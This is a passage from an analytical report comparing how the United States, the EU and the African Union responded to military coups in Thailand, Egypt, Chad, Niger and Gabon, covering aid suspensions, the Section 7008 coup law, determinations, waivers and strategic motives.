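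Trade between Thailand and the EU reached $45.1 billion in 2025, so lower tariffs could be worth far more to Thailand than the American grants. The freeze on trade talks therefore probably cost Thailand more than any other Western measure after the coup. The loss is hard to estimate because an agreement was probably still years away in 2014. The original talks were only 14 months old when the army took over, and the new ones have already lasted more than three and a half years.

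The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), of which Thailand is a founding member, imposed no penalty after either coup.

### Whether the 2019 election met the test

The coup law still had no general waiver in 2019, so full aid depended on a finding that Thailand had a democratically elected government. The State Department made that finding in July, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023), and weapons grants and military training resumed.

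Prayut was still prime minister. Under the constitution that took effect during his rule, 250 senators chosen by the junta voted alongside the 500 elected members of the lower house to select the prime minister, who needed 376 votes. With the senators behind him, Prayut could win with 126 elected members, about a quarter of the lower house, while a rival whom the senators opposed needed three-quarters. On 5 June 2019 Prayut won by 500 votes to 244, and all but one of the senators voted for him.

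Defenders of the American finding can point to Prayut's 251 votes in the lower house, a bare majority of the elected members. He would have beaten his opponent without the Senate. His part in the coup was no legal obstacle either. Washington had also lifted the same restrictions on Fiji after Frank Bainimarama, who led the 2006 coup there, won the 2014 election, so this was not a special favour to an ally.

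But Fiji's voters chose their whole parliament. In Thailand the small parties that gave Prayut his majority in the lower house knew how the senators would vote, so joining him was the obvious way into government. Their votes are weak evidence of what they would have done if the Senate had had no vote. The 2023 election shows how much the senators' votes could matter. The reformist Move Forward Party won the most seats, but most senators refused to back its candidate for prime minister and it could not form a government.

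The dispute is over what the test is for. Thailand passed narrowly if the test is whether most elected legislators support the government, but failed if it is whether voters had a fair chance to remove the people who had seized power, because the junta had given itself a third of the votes in advance. The second reading fits a law against coups better, since under the first a junta can give itself a large advantage and still get its aid back. The Congressional Research Service's *Thailand* (2026) says that the 2019 elections "nominally" ended military rule.

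The lack of a waiver may have encouraged a generous finding on Thailand in 2019. Bush's yearly waivers had let him aid Pakistan without calling its government democratically elected, but the State Department had to either make that claim about Thailand or keep withholding the aid.

### Why the treatment was mild

American officials were open about wanting to keep the alliance. Chanlett-Avery wrote that in 2006 they had to show disapproval without sacrificing a relationship that many considered crucial to competing with China in Southeast Asia. In 2014 Marciel told Congress that the administration was "mindful of our long-term strategic interests" and wanted to maintain its friendship with the Thai nation, "including the military". He did not name China, but Chanlett-Avery and colleagues report that analysts warned a breach could end American access to Thai bases and push Bangkok towards Beijing.

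Other analysts thought the danger was exaggerated, because Thailand did not want to depend too heavily on China. Much of Thailand's shift towards China also came before the 2014 coup. China had been selling Thailand advanced weapons since the 1980s and overtook the United States as its largest trading partner in 2010. American restraint may therefore have achieved little. This does not weaken the strategic explanation, which depends on what officials feared, whether or not they were right.

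Domestic support for the coups is a weaker explanation. Both coups followed mass protests against the government, and King Bhumibol reportedly endorsed the first afterwards. But parties loyal to Thaksin had won the last six nationwide elections as of 2015, so the protesters in Bangkok did not represent most voters. Marciel cited the protests as background but rejected the army's argument that they made a coup necessary. Washington applied the coup law despite the protests.

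The small amount of aid best explains why Washington applied the law so readily. It could obey Congress and condemn the generals while giving up very little. Von Soest and Wahman, summarising their study for Good Authority, a political science site, name Thailand among the countries whose coups brought EU or American sanctions, though such a list cannot show how light the penalty was. The small amount of aid does not explain why the Cobra Gold exercise went ahead, because the exercise did not depend on the suspended aid. The wish to keep the alliance is a more convincing reason for that decision.

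Thailand is therefore weak evidence of what Washington does when applying the law would mean giving up a lot. Egypt's army removed an elected president less than a year before Prayut's coup. Far more military aid was at stake there, and the State Department never decided whether a coup had taken place.

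## Egypt after the 2013 coup

Egypt was receiving about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid when its army removed President Mohamed Morsi on 3 July 2013. That was more than 270 times the sum Washington suspended after Thailand's coup the following year. The coup law would have stopped nearly all of Egypt's aid, but the State Department avoided applying the law by never deciding whether a coup had taken place. The African Union suspended Egypt within two days, then readmitted it less than a year later under the general who had led the takeover. The EU never used its essential elements clause against Egypt, and in 2024 it promised the country about €7.4 billion.

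### The removal of Morsi

Morsi came from the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that was illegal from 1954 to 2011. He won the presidency in a June 2012 run-off with 51.7 per cent of the vote. *Egypt in Crisis* (Sharp 2013), a briefing for Congress, describes him as Egypt's first freely and fairly elected president. American officials therefore could not easily argue, as they had over Niger in 2010, that the ousted leader no longer counted as duly elected. The closest thing to support for that argument was Morsi's November 2012 decree exempting his decisions from judicial review, but he later withdrew the exemption.

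The decree turned many Egyptians against him, and so did the economy, as growth stalled, prices rose and fuel ran short. In a Gallup poll shortly before his removal, 80 per cent of Egyptians said the country was worse off than before Hosni Mubarak, its ruler for three decades, resigned in 2011. In the spring of 2013 young activists started Tamarod ("rebellion"), a petition campaign to withdraw confidence in the president, and by the end of June hundreds of thousands of people were in the streets demanding that he go. *U.S. Foreign Aid and Morsi's Ouster* (Jahangiri and Aziz, 2013) cites a newspaper report in which the billionaire Naguib Sawiris admitted to giving Tamarod money.

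On 3 July the army, under Defence Minister Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, arrested Morsi, suspended the constitution and made the country's most senior constitutional judge interim president. Sisi said the army did not want to rule.

Morsi's supporters set up protest camps in two squares in greater Cairo and refused to leave. Security forces killed 53 protesters on 8 July and another 81 on 27 July, while American, European and Arab diplomats tried to broker a compromise. On 14 August soldiers and police cleared the camps with live ammunition. The Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2026) reports that the crackdown killed at least 1,150 demonstrators. The interim government brought back emergency law, and by the end of the year it had declared the Brotherhood a terrorist organisation.

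### A decision not to decide

Deputy Secretary of State William Burns privately briefed senior senators on 25 July, three weeks after the coup. ABC News' *Obama Admin* (2013) quotes an official explaining that the law did not require a formal finding and that "it is not in our national interest to make such a determination".

The next day reporters pressed the department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, on what this meant. Wittes (2013), in *If You Think You Had a Bad Day on Friday*, reprinted the exchange. Psaki called Egypt a "stabilizing pillar" of regional peace and said continued aid would encourage a return to elected civilian government. She also said millions of Egyptians had legitimate grievances against Morsi. She could not name an earlier case in which officials had declined to decide. When a reporter asked whether they had reached a private conclusion, she replied, "We have determined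 that we do not need to make a determination."

Her answers conflated two questions. Egypt's importance is relevant to whether to keep paying aid, but not to whether soldiers deposed an elected president, which is a matter of fact. A waiver is meant to settle the question of aid, but the coup law had none in 2013, and the administration in effect used its silence about whether a coup had occurred as a waiver.

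Critics responded by citing the wording of the law. One commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, observed that the ban makes no exception for elected leaders who govern badly or become unpopular. It supported continuing the aid but objected to the statute's rigidity. A second Council commentary, *Egypt, Obama, Coups, and Law*, accused the administration of ignoring the law while claiming to study the facts. The law professor Noah Feldman (2013) similarly argued that Congress had designed the ban to constrain the president.

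The text also supports the critics. Section 7008 prohibits spending on the government of any country "whose duly elected head of government is deposed" by the military, and it mentions an official determination only as a condition for resuming aid. On that reading, the ban begins with the coup itself, whether or not U.S. officials have called it one. The administration's reading has some logic, since somebody has to apply the law before the money stops, but it means that the ban restrains only administrations that are willing to apply it.

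Congress was as responsible as President Barack Obama for the exception made for Egypt, because it could have stopped the aid itself. Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the subcommittee that handled the foreign aid bill, said that "our law is clear", according to The Jewish Press. But on 31 July the Senate voted 86 to 13 against an amendment by Senator Rand Paul that would have redirected the aid and halted weapons deliveries until Egypt held democratic elections.

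John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the State Department, proposed a more honest route, in which Secretary of State John Kerry would find that a coup had occurred and Congress would then pass a waiver like the one it had given Pakistan in 2001. He noted broad support in Congress for keeping the military aid, so such a bill would probably have passed. But aid would have stopped until it did, and the finding would have angered the generals while American diplomats were trying to talk them out of attacking the camps. The second concern no longer applied once security forces attacked the camps on 14 August, but the State Department still made no finding.

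Mali offers a close comparison because the same administration dealt with it a year earlier. Officers there overthrew an elected president in March 2012, and the United States cut off security aid while continuing food and humanitarian aid, as Jahangiri and Aziz note. Mali had some strategic value to Washington, since a branch of Al Qaeda was gaining ground in its north. It had no mass movement on Egypt's scale demanding the president's removal, but the law does not recognise that real difference. The two countries differed far more in what a cut-off would put at risk, and officials themselves cited the risks in Egypt as a reason to avoid one there.

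### Withheld weapons, 2013 to 2015

The administration did impose penalties. On 24 July 2013 it stopped delivery of four F-16 fighters, and the day after the August killings Obama cancelled Bright Star, a large joint exercise. On 18 August officials put economic aid on hold. One told the New York Times that they had stopped spending wherever a coup finding would have required it, because "we don't want to flout the law". This was only partly true. According to Sharp, none of the $241 million in economic aid had gone out by then, but the Egyptian armed forces had already received $650 million of that year's military aid.

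On 9 October the administration went further and announced that it would withhold F-16s, Apache attack helicopters, Harpoon missiles, tank kits and $260 million in cash for the government until it saw credible progress towards an elected civilian government. It continued to provide spare parts, training and support for border security and counterterrorism.

The United States did penalize a valued partner, and in dollars this penalty was much heavier than Thailand's. But Obama could end the hold whenever he chose, which a formal ban would not have allowed. In April 2014, a month before Egypt's presidential election, the administration released ten Apache helicopters from the hold, although Kerry told Egypt's foreign minister that he could not yet certify any steps towards a democratic transition.

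The State Department also tried that month to commit $650 million in military aid, largely to pay American manufacturers for equipment that Egypt had already ordered. Senator Leahy put a hold on the money after an Egyptian judge recommended death sentences for 683 people in a single case. He demanded convincing evidence that Egypt's government was committed to the rule of law (Sharp, 2014, *Egypt*). Such holds have no legal force, but administrations usually respect them. Most of the money eventually went through.

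Obama released the remaining F-16s, missiles and tank kits on 31 March 2015. Egypt had an elected president by then, but it had been without a lower house of parliament since June 2012 and did not elect a new one until late 2015. The timing fits security needs better than democratic progress, since Egypt had just joined a Saudi-led air campaign in Yemen and a branch of Islamic State was attacking its soldiers in the Sinai Peninsula.

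Obama also changed how the aid worked, which may have mattered more than the hold. Egypt had long enjoyed "cash flow financing", which let it order weapons years ahead and pay for them from aid that Congress had not yet approved. If the aid stopped, the US government would owe the manufacturers, so American officials had a financial reason never to apply the coup law to Egypt. Jahangiri and Aziz cite a press estimate of $2 billion in penalties. Obama said he would end the arrangement from fiscal year 2018 and limit new purchases to counterterrorism, border security, Sinai security and maritime security, along with the upkeep of existing equipment. The Congressional Research Service says the Biden administration may have later restored the arrangement.

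### The exemption Congress wrote for Egypt

In January 2014, Obama signed a funding act that made aid available to Egypt "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrode the coup law. To keep aid legal, the administration no longer had to rely solely on its silence about whether a coup had occurred. Sharp reports that the administration asked for the notwithstanding wording. Congress has included such language for Egypt ever since.

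Congress's 2001 law on aid to Pakistan had at least named the coup provision it was setting aside. The language for Egypt does not mention a coup, so members could vote to continue the aid without saying whether they thought one had happened in July 2013.

Congress attached new conditions to Egypt's aid for fiscal year 2014. The appropriations act allowed Secretary of State John Kerry to release $975 million once he certified that Egypt had held a constitutional referendum and was taking steps to support a democratic transition. He could release a further $576.8 million after certifying that Egypt had held presidential and parliamentary elections and that the new government was taking steps to govern democratically. On paper, these conditions were stricter than the coup law, which requires only that an elected government has taken office. The act also lacked the national security waiver that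 Congress had attached to its democracy conditions on Egypt in the previous two years.

The exceptions removed much of the effect of the certification requirement. Without any certification, the administration could spend what was needed to continue existing contracts, although it could not deliver the goods. It could also pay for counterterrorism, border security and nonproliferation programmes, and for development in the Sinai. Congress restored the waiver the following year, and Kerry used it on 12 May 2015.

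The exemption also means that none of Egypt's U.S. aid depends on a finding that its government was democratically elected. The State Department has therefore never had to make that finding about Sisi's government, as it did about Thailand's in 2019.

### Human rights conditions and their waivers

Congress first tied part of Egypt's military aid to democracy in fiscal year 2012, before the coup. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton waived the condition in March 2012, when a council of generals governed Egypt, and Kerry waived it in May 2013, when Morsi was president. The Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2018) lists both waivers. They suggest that Washington spared Egypt after the coup to protect its relationship with the Egyptian armed forces, as it had done whoever governed, and not because it preferred a general to an Islamist.

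The conditions have applied to a minority of the aid. In fiscal years 2016 and 2017 they covered $195 million, or 15 per cent of the military grant, and they later covered $320 million, about a quarter. The table lists some of the main decisions.

| Date | Sum under conditions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $195 million | Waived, but held in reserve until officials saw progress on democracy |
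| September 2023 | $320 million | $235 million waived, $85 million withheld |
| September 2024 | $320 million | $225 million waived, $95 million released for progress on political prisoners |
| October 2026 | $320 million | All waived |

The conditions did cost Egypt some aid. In 2017 the Trump administration decided to redirect $65.7 million of Egypt's military aid elsewhere. It cited both a strategic grievance over Egypt's ties with North Korea and human rights concerns over a restrictive new law on nongovernmental organisations and the lack of progress on the 2013 convictions of American and Egyptian staff of such groups.

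Egypt lost more aid under President Joe Biden. In September 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken withheld $85 million because Egypt had not made enough progress in releasing political prisoners, according to Trends MENA, a regional news site. Senator Ben Cardin then put a hold on the $235 million that Blinken had waived. Sharp's *Egypt* (2024) described Blinken's decisions of September 2024 as the first under Biden that took no military aid away from Egypt, but four months later officials moved to send $95 million of it to Lebanon. In all, the administration and Congress withheld or redirected $750 million, about 14 per cent, of Egypt's military aid for fiscal years 2020 to 2023.

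Washington has not always waived its conditions on aid to Egypt, but critics can fairly object that the penalty never threatened the relationship. About three-quarters of the grant faced no human rights test, and for years Congress let officials exempt counterterrorism and border security spending from the conditions, as Sharp (2022) notes in *Egypt*. Even if officials withheld all $320 million of the conditional aid in a given year, Egypt's government could still count on $980 million of the usual $1.3 billion.

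The pressure has since eased. When President Donald Trump froze foreign aid for a 90-day review in January 2025, he exempted military aid to Israel and Egypt. For fiscal year 2026, Congress raised Egypt's military grant to $1.375 billion, $75 million above its usual level. It kept conditions on $320 million but moved the list of them from the act to an explanatory statement. Since October 2023, the Biden and Trump administrations have also notified Congress of about $12 billion in arms sales to Egypt, more than nine times the usual annual grant.

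On 1 October 2026 the State Department announced that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had waived the human rights conditions on $320 million in military aid. His letter to Congress cited Egypt's "helpful role" in the war with Iran, in which it had mediated between Washington and Tehran, according to ABC News' *Rubio waives human rights restrictions to release $320M in military aid* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US waives rights conditions for $320 million in military aid to Egypt* reports that his legal ground was that the aid was necessary for "counterterrorism, border security, or nonproliferation programs". Two years earlier, Blinken had also cited Egypt's mediation, in that case in Gaza. Both men had to give a reason in writing, which no one had to do in 2013.

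### The African Union's suspension and readmission

The African Union's Peace and Security Council suspended Egypt on 5 July 2013, two days after the coup. It found that Morsi's removal did not conform to Egypt's constitution and was therefore an unconstitutional change of government, whatever the size of the protests. The US State Department consistently avoided reaching that conclusion.

Egypt's suspension lasted just over eleven months. Sisi resigned from the army in March 2014 to run for president, and in May he won 96.9 per cent of the vote against a single opponent. To raise turnout, the authorities gave public employees a holiday, threatened to fine non-voters and kept the polls open for an extra day. EU observers said the authorities had run the election in line with the law but in an environment "falling short of constitutional principles". Sisi took office on 8 June, and the council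 lifted the suspension on 17 June.

This is hard to reconcile with article 25(4) of the African Charter on Democracy, which bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that restore democratic order. Sisi had led the takeover and announced it on television. His resignation from the army made no difference, because the bar applies to coup leaders whether or not they are still in the military.

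Egypt has never signed the charter, so it broke no treaty obligation. But in early 2010 the African Union's heads of state had adopted the same rule as a decision for all members, so Egypt's refusal to sign does not explain why the council ignored the Union's own policy.

Egypt's weight in the Union is one possible explanation. It was one of five countries that together paid about two-thirds of the members' contributions to the budget, and its absence left the continent's diplomacy without one of its largest states. Sisi chaired the Union in 2019.

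Other cases make that explanation less certain. General Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz seized power in Mauritania in 2008, won an election the next year and got his country's seat back, although Mauritania had little money or influence to offer. This was before the 2010 decision. In Madagascar, by contrast, southern African governments pressed Andry Rajoelina, who had taken power in 2009 with the army's support, to stay out of the 2013 election, and he did. The rule could work when neighbouring governments were willing to insist on it. Nobody with comparable influence over Cairo tried, which may reflect Egypt's importance or merely incumbents' dislike of telling a new president to resign. Gabon and Guinea have since returned to the Union after their coup leaders won elections.

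### The European Union, from licences to loans

The EU's association agreement with Egypt, in force since 2004, contains an essential elements clause. The EU had no such clause in force with Pakistan in 1999 or Thailand in 2014. It did not invoke its clause with Egypt when the army removed Morsi or after the killings in August.

On 21 August 2013 EU foreign ministers agreed to suspend export licences for equipment that Egypt could use for internal repression, and to review their security assistance. They kept economic and social aid going, arguing that ordinary Egyptians should not suffer for the army's conduct. A few governments had already acted alone. Denmark had suspended development projects run directly with the Egyptian government, and Britain had suspended projects with the security forces and revoked some export licences.

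The ministers acted seven weeks after the coup, in response to the bloodshed, and left each government to judge which exports their agreement covered. In 2014 and 2015 France sold Egypt 24 Rafale fighters, several warships and two helicopter carriers. The Rafale deal, which included a frigate and missiles, was worth an estimated $5.9 billion, and French loans covered about half of it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Fighters and frigates are poorly suited to clearing protesters from a city square, so France could say that it had kept to the agreement. But Egypt's generals learned from the sales that they could get advanced weapons from an EU member while Washington was withholding its own.

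In March 2024 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, travelled to Cairo with several heads of government to sign a "strategic and comprehensive partnership". The EU promised €7.4 billion for 2024 to 2027: €5 billion in cheap loans to support the budget, €1.8 billion in investment and €600 million in grants, including €200 million for managing migration. Egypt was then short of foreign currency and negotiating a larger programme with the International Monetary Fund.

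EU loans of this kind carry a political precondition. In a 2020 decision covering ten countries, the EU required each borrower to respect effective democratic mechanisms, including a multi-party parliamentary system, as well as the rule of law and human rights. For Egypt, the EU softened the wording to require only that the country keep taking concrete and credible steps towards respecting such mechanisms.

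The change matters because Egypt could hardly have met the usual test. Sisi won his third term in December 2023 with 89.6 per cent of the vote, and Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, classes the country as "Not Free". But a government can nearly always point to steps towards meeting the test, so the new condition, like the one for Bush's certifications on Pakistan, was hard to fail. Egypt's list of steps includes a national human rights strategy, a commission on pardons for political prisoners and a "national dialogue" that left out the Muslim Brotherhood.

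The Commission judged that Egypt had met the precondition and paid the first €1 billion at the end of December 2024. The Council of the EU had approved that loan under an urgent procedure that did not involve the European Parliament. The Parliament and the Council approved the other €4 billion in 2025, to be paid in instalments tied to agreed reforms.

### What Egypt's partners stood to lose

In August 2013, General James Mattis, who had recently retired as commander of American forces in the Middle East, said the United States needed Egypt for the Suez Canal, the peace treaty with Israel, permission to fly over its territory and the fight against violent extremists. The United States had all of these interests before the coup, so they were not invented to excuse it.

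The canal argument is mainly about how fast US warships can pass, since an 1888 convention keeps the canal open to ships of all nations and Egypt depends on the fees. Egypt gives the US Navy expedited passage, which lets warships reach the Persian Gulf quickly in a crisis. Several reportedly made the trip in early 2026 as Trump built up forces against Iran. Losing that priority would have slowed American deployments without blocking them.

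The bigger worry was that cutting aid would endanger Egypt's peace treaty with Israel. American aid to Egypt grew out of the 1979 settlement, and Israeli officials reportedly urged Washington to continue it after the coup. But the treaty promises no aid, and the United States is not a party to it. The American commitment was in a separate letter from the secretary of defence, which made any financing subject to the approval of Congress. Egypt's army also had its own reasons to keep the peace. In the months after the coup, it was sending tanks and Apache helicopters into demilitarised parts of the Sinai, with Israel's permission, to fight militants who threatened both countries. The generals had little apparent reason to give up this arrangement over an aid dispute, though the consequences of misjudging them would have been enormous.

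Migration mattered more to Europeans, particularly by 2024. Egypt has more than 108 million people, and the United Nations estimates that over 3 million Sudanese have fled there since war broke out in Sudan in 2023. Egyptian authorities have largely stopped smugglers' boats from leaving Egypt's coast since 2016, although many Egyptians reach Italy through Libya. European governments feared that an economic collapse in Egypt would drive more people to Europe. That is a serious argument for lending to Egypt, but it does not show that Egypt was becoming more democratic, which the loan's precondition required.

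### Popular support and Gulf money

In a Pew survey of April 2014, 54 per cent of Egyptians favoured the army's removal of Morsi and 43 per cent opposed it. Supporters compared it with the events of 2011, when the army eased out Mubarak after mass protests and few foreign governments objected. Unlike Morsi, however, Mubarak had never won a fair election.

The legal scholar Ozan Varol has argued that some coups are justified and that American law is wrong to treat all coups alike. I-CONnect's *Egypt*, a post on a constitutional law blog, discussed whether Egypt's might be justified. In what Varol calls a "democratic coup", the army overthrows an authoritarian government, holds free elections soon afterwards and hands power to the winners. Egypt's coup did not fit that definition, because the army overthrew an elected president and its commander later became president. Someone watching the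 crowds in early July could reasonably have hoped for a better outcome, but the EU and the African Union could no longer cite that hope by the time they resumed normal dealings with Egypt.

The best argument that punishment would have failed is that Gulf states were providing Egypt with far more money than the United States was. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which were glad to see the Brotherhood fall, had provided at least $12 billion by August 2013 and had pledged over $18 billion by June 2014. Total American aid was about $1.55 billion a year. The pattern has lasted. In February 2024, weeks before von der Leyen's visit, an Emirati state fund agreed to invest $35 billion in Egypt, more than four times the EU's whole package.

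Gulf money could not fully replace American military aid. Egypt had built its armed forces around American equipment for more than thirty years, and by some estimates American aid paid for as much as 80 per cent of what they bought. A Gulf state could pay for new French or Russian aircraft, but it could not legally supply American spare parts without US consent. A full cut-off would have grounded part of Egypt's air force over time, but nobody knows whether that prospect would have changed Sisi's plans.

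After the August killings, Marc Lynch, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued that American officials could no longer pretend that the aid gave them influence, because the army had done what they had explicitly told it not to do. Washington had declined in July to call the generals' takeover a coup, so by August the generals had good reason to think that the aid would continue whatever they did. This weakens the argument, which defenders of the aid can make, that the army's defiance shows a cut-off would have achieved nothing.

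## Chad, Niger and Gabon: three African takeovers treated differently

Between April 2021 and August 2023, soldiers took power in Chad, Niger and Gabon. Chad kept its African Union seat, and the United States never applied the coup law to it. Niger, which hosted an American drone base, lost most of its aid, but only after US officials had avoided a coup determination for 76 days. Gabon also lost aid, and a year after its coup it became the first country to benefit from the coup law's waiver. These three cases are easier to compare than Egypt and Thailand because France had soldiers stationed in all three countries and largely the same governments and organisations judged the takeovers.

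### Chad: an army succession

President Idriss Déby had ruled Chad since seizing power in a rebellion in 1990. On 20 April 2021, a week after an election that would have given him a sixth term, an army spokesman announced his death on state television. He had reportedly been wounded while visiting troops fighting rebels from Libya. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chad* (2021), the spokesman also announced that the government and the National Assembly were dissolved and that a military council under Déby's son, General Mahamat Déby, would take over. Under the constitution, the head of the National Assembly should have become interim president.

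The African Union sent a fact-finding mission and then let Chad keep its seat. In its decision of 14 May, the African Union Peace and Security Council (2021) repeated its "total rejection" of unconstitutional changes of government, but also cited Chad's "pivotal role" in fighting terrorism and the mission's finding that foreign mercenaries were attacking the country. Instead of penalising Chad, the Council required the transition to end within 18 months, with no extension, and the members of the military council to keep their promise not to stand for election.

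In *AU balancing act on Chad's coup sets a disturbing precedent*, Handy (2021) reported that some Council members wanted to suspend Chad immediately, while its neighbours opposed suspension because they thought it would destabilise the country. He also doubted the finding about mercenaries, because there was little evidence that the rebels were foreign and the African convention on mercenaries does not cover people fighting in their own country.

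The Council had a possible legal excuse, because nobody had deposed Déby and article 23 of the African Charter on Democracy first lists a coup against a democratically elected government. But the article introduces its list with "inter alia", so other illegal seizures of power can count. The Union had also faced an almost identical case in Guinea, which it suspended within a week after the president died in December 2008 and the army pushed aside the head of the National Assembly and took over.

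Mali's case is even closer in time to Chad's. On 24 May 2021 Colonel Assimi Goïta arrested the interim president and prime minister, who had taken office unelected after his first coup in 2020. The African Union Peace and Security Council (2021) suspended Mali on 1 June, 18 days after it had spared Chad. Mali was also under attack from jihadists, and its interim president had no better electoral mandate than the man the army had bypassed in Chad. This was Goïta's second coup in nine months, which is a fair reason for less patience. But Chad also supplied soldiers for other countries' wars, including Mali's, and the Council mentioned this kind of contribution when it spared Chad, although enforcers rarely refer to a state's strategic value in the text of a decision.

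Another explanation, from Handy, is that the Council tends to follow the wishes of the region concerned. The West African bloc ECOWAS had suspended Mali two days before the Union did, whereas Central African governments had welcomed Chad's military transition. This helps explain the decision, but it only partly competes with the strategic explanation, since the neighbours were themselves worried about what would happen if Chad became unstable.

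Chad's rulers then broke both conditions. In October 2022 a national dialogue extended the transition by two years and allowed Mahamat Déby to run for president, and security forces killed dozens of protesters. The Council still did not suspend Chad. Déby won the election of May 2024 with about 61 per cent of the vote. The chairman of the Union's Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, a former prime minister of Chad, did not congratulate him. The African Union's *Clarification* (2024) explained that the Council had formally barred the military from standing. But the Council later congratulated Chad and listed it among countries that had "successfully" held elections, according to *Can AU's anti-coup norm survive a scenario in which the military leaders* (Dersso, 2025). Dersso directs Amani Africa, a research group that follows the Union.

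France supported the takeover more openly. President Emmanuel Macron attended Déby's funeral, sat beside his son, and promised that France would let nobody threaten Chad's stability. His foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, defended the military council, saying that the head of the National Assembly had declined the post and security conditions were exceptional. France ran its Sahel military operation from Chad's capital. After Chadian forces killed protesters later that month, Macron said he supported an inclusive transition, not a hereditary succession, but France took no action against the council. When Goïta arrested Mali's interim leaders in May, Macron called it an unacceptable "coup within a coup", and France suspended joint operations with the Malian army for a month.

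American officials never called the events in Chad a coup. The White House supported a transition "in accordance with the Chadian constitution", according to Reuters' *White House offers condolences on death of Chadian president Deby* (2021). Taken literally, that meant handing power to the head of the National Assembly. The Congressional Research Service quotes an American request for a transition to "a civilian-led government", but the request did not say who should lead that government or when it should take office. Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online magazine critical of US military intervention, argued that Washington had long followed France's lead and treated Déby as essential to regional security.

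The US coup law applies less clearly to Chad than the African Union rule does. It covers cases where the military deposes a "duly elected" head of government, but Déby died of wounds, and few outsiders had considered his elections fair. His constitutional successor led a legislature whose elections were overdue. A government lawyer could reasonably have concluded that the law did not apply, so the US response is weak evidence of selective enforcement. However, this does not explain why American officials avoided the word "coup". They had used it for Guinea in 2008, and they had used it for Honduras without applying the law.

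### Niger: 76 days without a finding

On 26 July 2023 Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, who had taken office two years earlier in the country's first peaceful transfer of power since independence. According to Crisis Group's *Impacts of Section 7008, the 'Coup Restriction', on U.S. Policy in Niger* (2023), the United States had about 1,100 troops in the country and flew surveillance aircraft from Niamey and from a base at Agadez that had cost more than $100 million. It had also given Niger over $500 million in military equipment and training between 2012 and 2021.

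The EU immediately stopped budget support to Niger and security cooperation with it. The United States suspended military cooperation and, on 5 August, paused nearly $200 million in other aid. It did not make a coup determination until 10 October. Officials told reporters they had first wanted to try every way of preserving constitutional order, including asking the generals to restore civilian rule within four months (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. declares ouster of Niger's president a coup, suspends military aid*, 2023). By late August, two senior Republicans, Michael McCaul and Jim Risch, had complained that the delay left America's friends in the region unsure how it would act on its "abundant rhetoric about democracy" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul, Risch Statement on Recent Coup in Gabon*, 2023).

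Like the critics of the Egypt decision, Crisis Group read the ban as taking effect with the coup itself. But if a coup collapses within days or weeks, lawyers can argue that nobody was ever finally deposed. The State Department had allowed a similar grace period after the January 2022 coup in Burkina Faso, taking 26 days to reach a finding, and it took almost three times as long for Niger. It took 54 days for Gabon, which had no American base, so Niger was not alone in getting a long delay, although officials may have been reluctant to rule on Gabon while Niger's case was still open.

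The delay also did little for the junta, because most of the money had already stopped. It mainly kept open the possibility of restoring aid quickly if Bazoum returned. Washington had a strategic reason to want him back, since he had welcomed American forces. In Chad, by contrast, the takeover left a partner's family and army in charge. France also took a harder line in Niger than in Chad. Although it had about 1,500 soldiers in Niger, it refused to recognise the junta and supported ECOWAS's threat to reverse the coup by force. Hosting a foreign base helps a junta get lenient treatment only if the base's owners expect the new rulers to let them keep it.

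The determination led the U.S. State Department to suspend, under the coup law, nearly $200 million in aid that it had already paused. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a separate American aid agency, stopped preparing a $302 million transport programme and halted new work on an earlier agreement. The EastAfrican's *US says Niger military staged coup, slashes aid* (2023) put the total at more than $500 million, over 100 times what Washington suspended after Thailand's 2014 coup. Humanitarian, food and health aid continued. The cuts count against the view that the United States enforces the coup law only where it has nothing to lose.

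The American troops stayed, which the coup law allowed. The Pentagon had already gathered its personnel at Niamey and Agadez, Lopez reported for its news service in *U.S. Says July Ouster of Niger's Government Was a Coup*. Surveillance flights were now only for protecting them, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. The United States therefore kept the base it wanted in Niger, even though Niger had lost the American help it wanted.

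Niger's rulers ended that arrangement in March 2024, declaring the US military presence illegal after a tense visit by senior American officials. The two governments agreed on a withdrawal by 15 September, and the United States handed over its Agadez base in August. Niger's prime minister, Ali Lamine Zeine, told the Washington Post that the Americans had stayed on Nigerien soil doing nothing while terrorists killed people. He also resented American warnings about Niger's dealings with Russia and Iran, so the aid suspension was probably one of several causes.

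It is hard to say whether leniency would have saved the base. A longer delay would still have left military cooperation with the generals suspended, and a waiver would have rewarded them for overthrowing an American partner. France's experience in Chad gives little reason to think leniency would have worked. France had supported Chad's military council from the first week, but Chad ended their defence agreement in November 2024, and the last French troops left two months later.

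### Gabon: from coup finding to waiver

Ali Bongo's family had ruled Gabon for more than half a century. On 30 August 2023, hours after officials declared him the winner of a disputed election, his cousin General Brice Oligui Nguema removed him. The U.S. State Department paused aid on 26 September and announced a coup determination on 23 October. It did not argue, as it had over Niger in 2010, that the ousted leader was not duly elected. Little aid was at stake, since Gabon had never been a major recipient, according to AFP's *US lifts Gabon sanctions after election* (2025). Washington also ended Gabon's tariff-free access to the American market in January 2024, which the coup law did not require.

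American policy changed that summer. Africa Confidential's *Washington bids to counter China's and Russia's military offers* reports that the United States was looking for new military partners in West Africa as it left Niger, and was worried about Chinese plans on Gabon's coast. Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell visited in July and said that a new Chinese training facility would probably lead to a growing Chinese military presence. On 7 August, two days after the handover at Agadez, Campbell signed the first waiver issued under the coup law.

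The U.S. State Department's *Certification Pursuant to Section 7008(b) of Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2024) waives the ban for "a maritime security assistance program for the government of Gabon" and states that the waiver is in the national security interest. The reasons are in a separate memorandum Campbell sent to Congress. The published text does not mention China, Niger or Gabon's progress towards elections, so outsiders have to infer the motive from the timing.

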